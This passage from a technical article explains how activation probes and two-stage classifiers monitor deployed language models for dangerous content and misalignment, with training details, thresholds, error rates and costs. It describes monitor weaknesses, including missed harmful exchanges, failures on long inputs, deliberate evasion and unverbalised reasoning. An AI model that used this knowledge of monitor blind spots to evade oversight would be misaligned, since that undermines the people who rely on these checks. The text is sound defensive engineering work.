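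Cunningham and colleagues cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance by using the fully fine-tuned model as the second stage. The moving-average probe and the single retrained layer were the best first stages, and the probe was best when the two stages together had to use less than 5% of the compute of the fine-tuned model alone. The two-stage system sometimes did slightly better than the fine-tuned model alone, because the two classifiers made different mistakes and the probe removed some of the fine-tuned model's false positives.

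That system forwards every input above a threshold, whereas Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds and forward only the inputs between them. A very high probe score therefore leads directly to a flag. Forwarding about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the confidence intervals were wide. Flagging inputs directly saves some computation, but it makes sense only if the probe's highest scores are very reliable.

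McKenzie and colleagues use a second model to classify the inputs whose probe scores are closest to the median. When that model was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, running it on 40% of inputs worked as well as running it on all of them. But half the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so the uncertain cases lay near the median. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the median request is almost certainly harmless, and this rule would select the wrong inputs. A deployed monitor needs thresholds based on the scores themselves.

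### A probe in front of a fine-tuned classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later system, which uses a probe on the deployed model as the first stage and a fine-tuned model as the second. The system checks whole exchanges, including the model's answer, for dangerous content about weapons. The probe gives a new score after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

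Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with the same harmless sentences as a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for those sentences. The researchers therefore average the scores of the last 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, and weight the loss at each position by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ)

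If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −3 and 2, the weights are 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. The probe can therefore give the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to stop an answer.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 with separate fine-tuned classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get dangerous information. They set every classifier to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe did better than a fine-tuned model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. The probe missed harmful answers in about 1.4% of the exchanges. Probes on fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe's main disadvantage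 was that it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the fine-tuned Haiku worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the two fine-tuned classifiers. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights were nearly as good. The probe ranked the exchanges less like Haiku than the other fine-tuned model did, which helps explain why the combination worked.

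The final system monitored Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a trial that scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. For those cases, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times Haiku's. The system flagged 0.05% of queries and cost about one-fortieth as much as an earlier system that ran one fine-tuned classifier on all traffic. Newer models and more efficient software account for part of that saving.

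A comparison with the previous two-stage system shows the probe's own contribution more clearly. That system's first stage was a small fine-tuned model that processed every exchange, used a third as much compute as the second stage, and forwarded about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the previous system averaged 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. With a probe that uses almost no compute and forwards 5.5% of traffic, the average is about 0.055 units, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the saving comes from removing the small model.

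The two earlier systems that used only fine-tuned classifiers for whole exchanges flagged 0.036% and 0.038% of production traffic, both lower rates than the probe system's.

### Other probes in use

The Gemini study informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in its products. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

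Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, built probes with the Japanese technology group Rakuten to detect personal information in the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents. The probes use features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. Goodfire reports in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* that the probes perform about as well as prompted language models at a much lower cost, and transfer from synthetic to real data much better than other probes.

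In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives another reason for this interest, which is that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so monitors that read only text may miss more. For Anthropic, this makes it more urgent to deploy monitors that use hidden states. The argument applies mainly to monitoring a model's own behaviour, because a separate classifier that checks a user's request has access to the same text as the model.

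### A procedure for choosing a monitor

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Gemini study co-author recommends using a language model rather than a probe for most classification tasks. The exceptions include tasks where cost matters a lot or the model's output may not be trustworthy. Monitoring heavy traffic is often one of these exceptions. A developer can choose a method in five steps.

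1. *Check access to hidden states.* A developer who uses a model through an interface that returns only text can't fit a probe to it, and needs a separate fine-tuned classifier or a prompted model. With access to the states, a probe should be the first thing to try. Retraining a copy of the last layer is a good second option if the developer can also run extra layers on the same states.

2. *Count the labelled examples.* With only a few dozen, start with a prompted model, and use the labels to check it. Synthetic examples can then provide enough training data for a probe, with some real examples from the intended setting mixed in. With thousands of labels, compare a probe, a retrained last layer and a small fine-tuned model. Choose between them on examples from sources that none of them trained on, since validation loss on familiar data can be misleading.

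3. *Compare input lengths.* If real inputs are about as long as the training texts, a mean or attention probe may be enough. If they are much longer, use a moving average or a maximum over short windows, and test on long harmful *and* long harmless inputs. If a probe still makes too many errors of either kind, adding long training texts may be worth the extra cost.

4. *Work out what each error costs.* If a flag only sends a request for a further check, a false positive rate of 5% may be acceptable, and a probe can do the screening alone. If a flag blocks a user, the rate usually has to be far lower, which calls for a second stage. Set the probe's threshold by the share of harmful inputs it must forward, then use the cost formula to see which second classifier is affordable. Measuring very low rates takes a lot of data. At a rate of 0.05%, 10,000 harmless texts produce about five false flags,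 and a count of five has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 12.

5. *Test the whole system, and repeat the tests after every model update.* People who deliberately try to evade a monitor may find weaknesses that no fixed test set contains, so the tests should include skilled attempts to do so. After an update, refit the probe on the new model's states and measure both error rates again before reusing any threshold.
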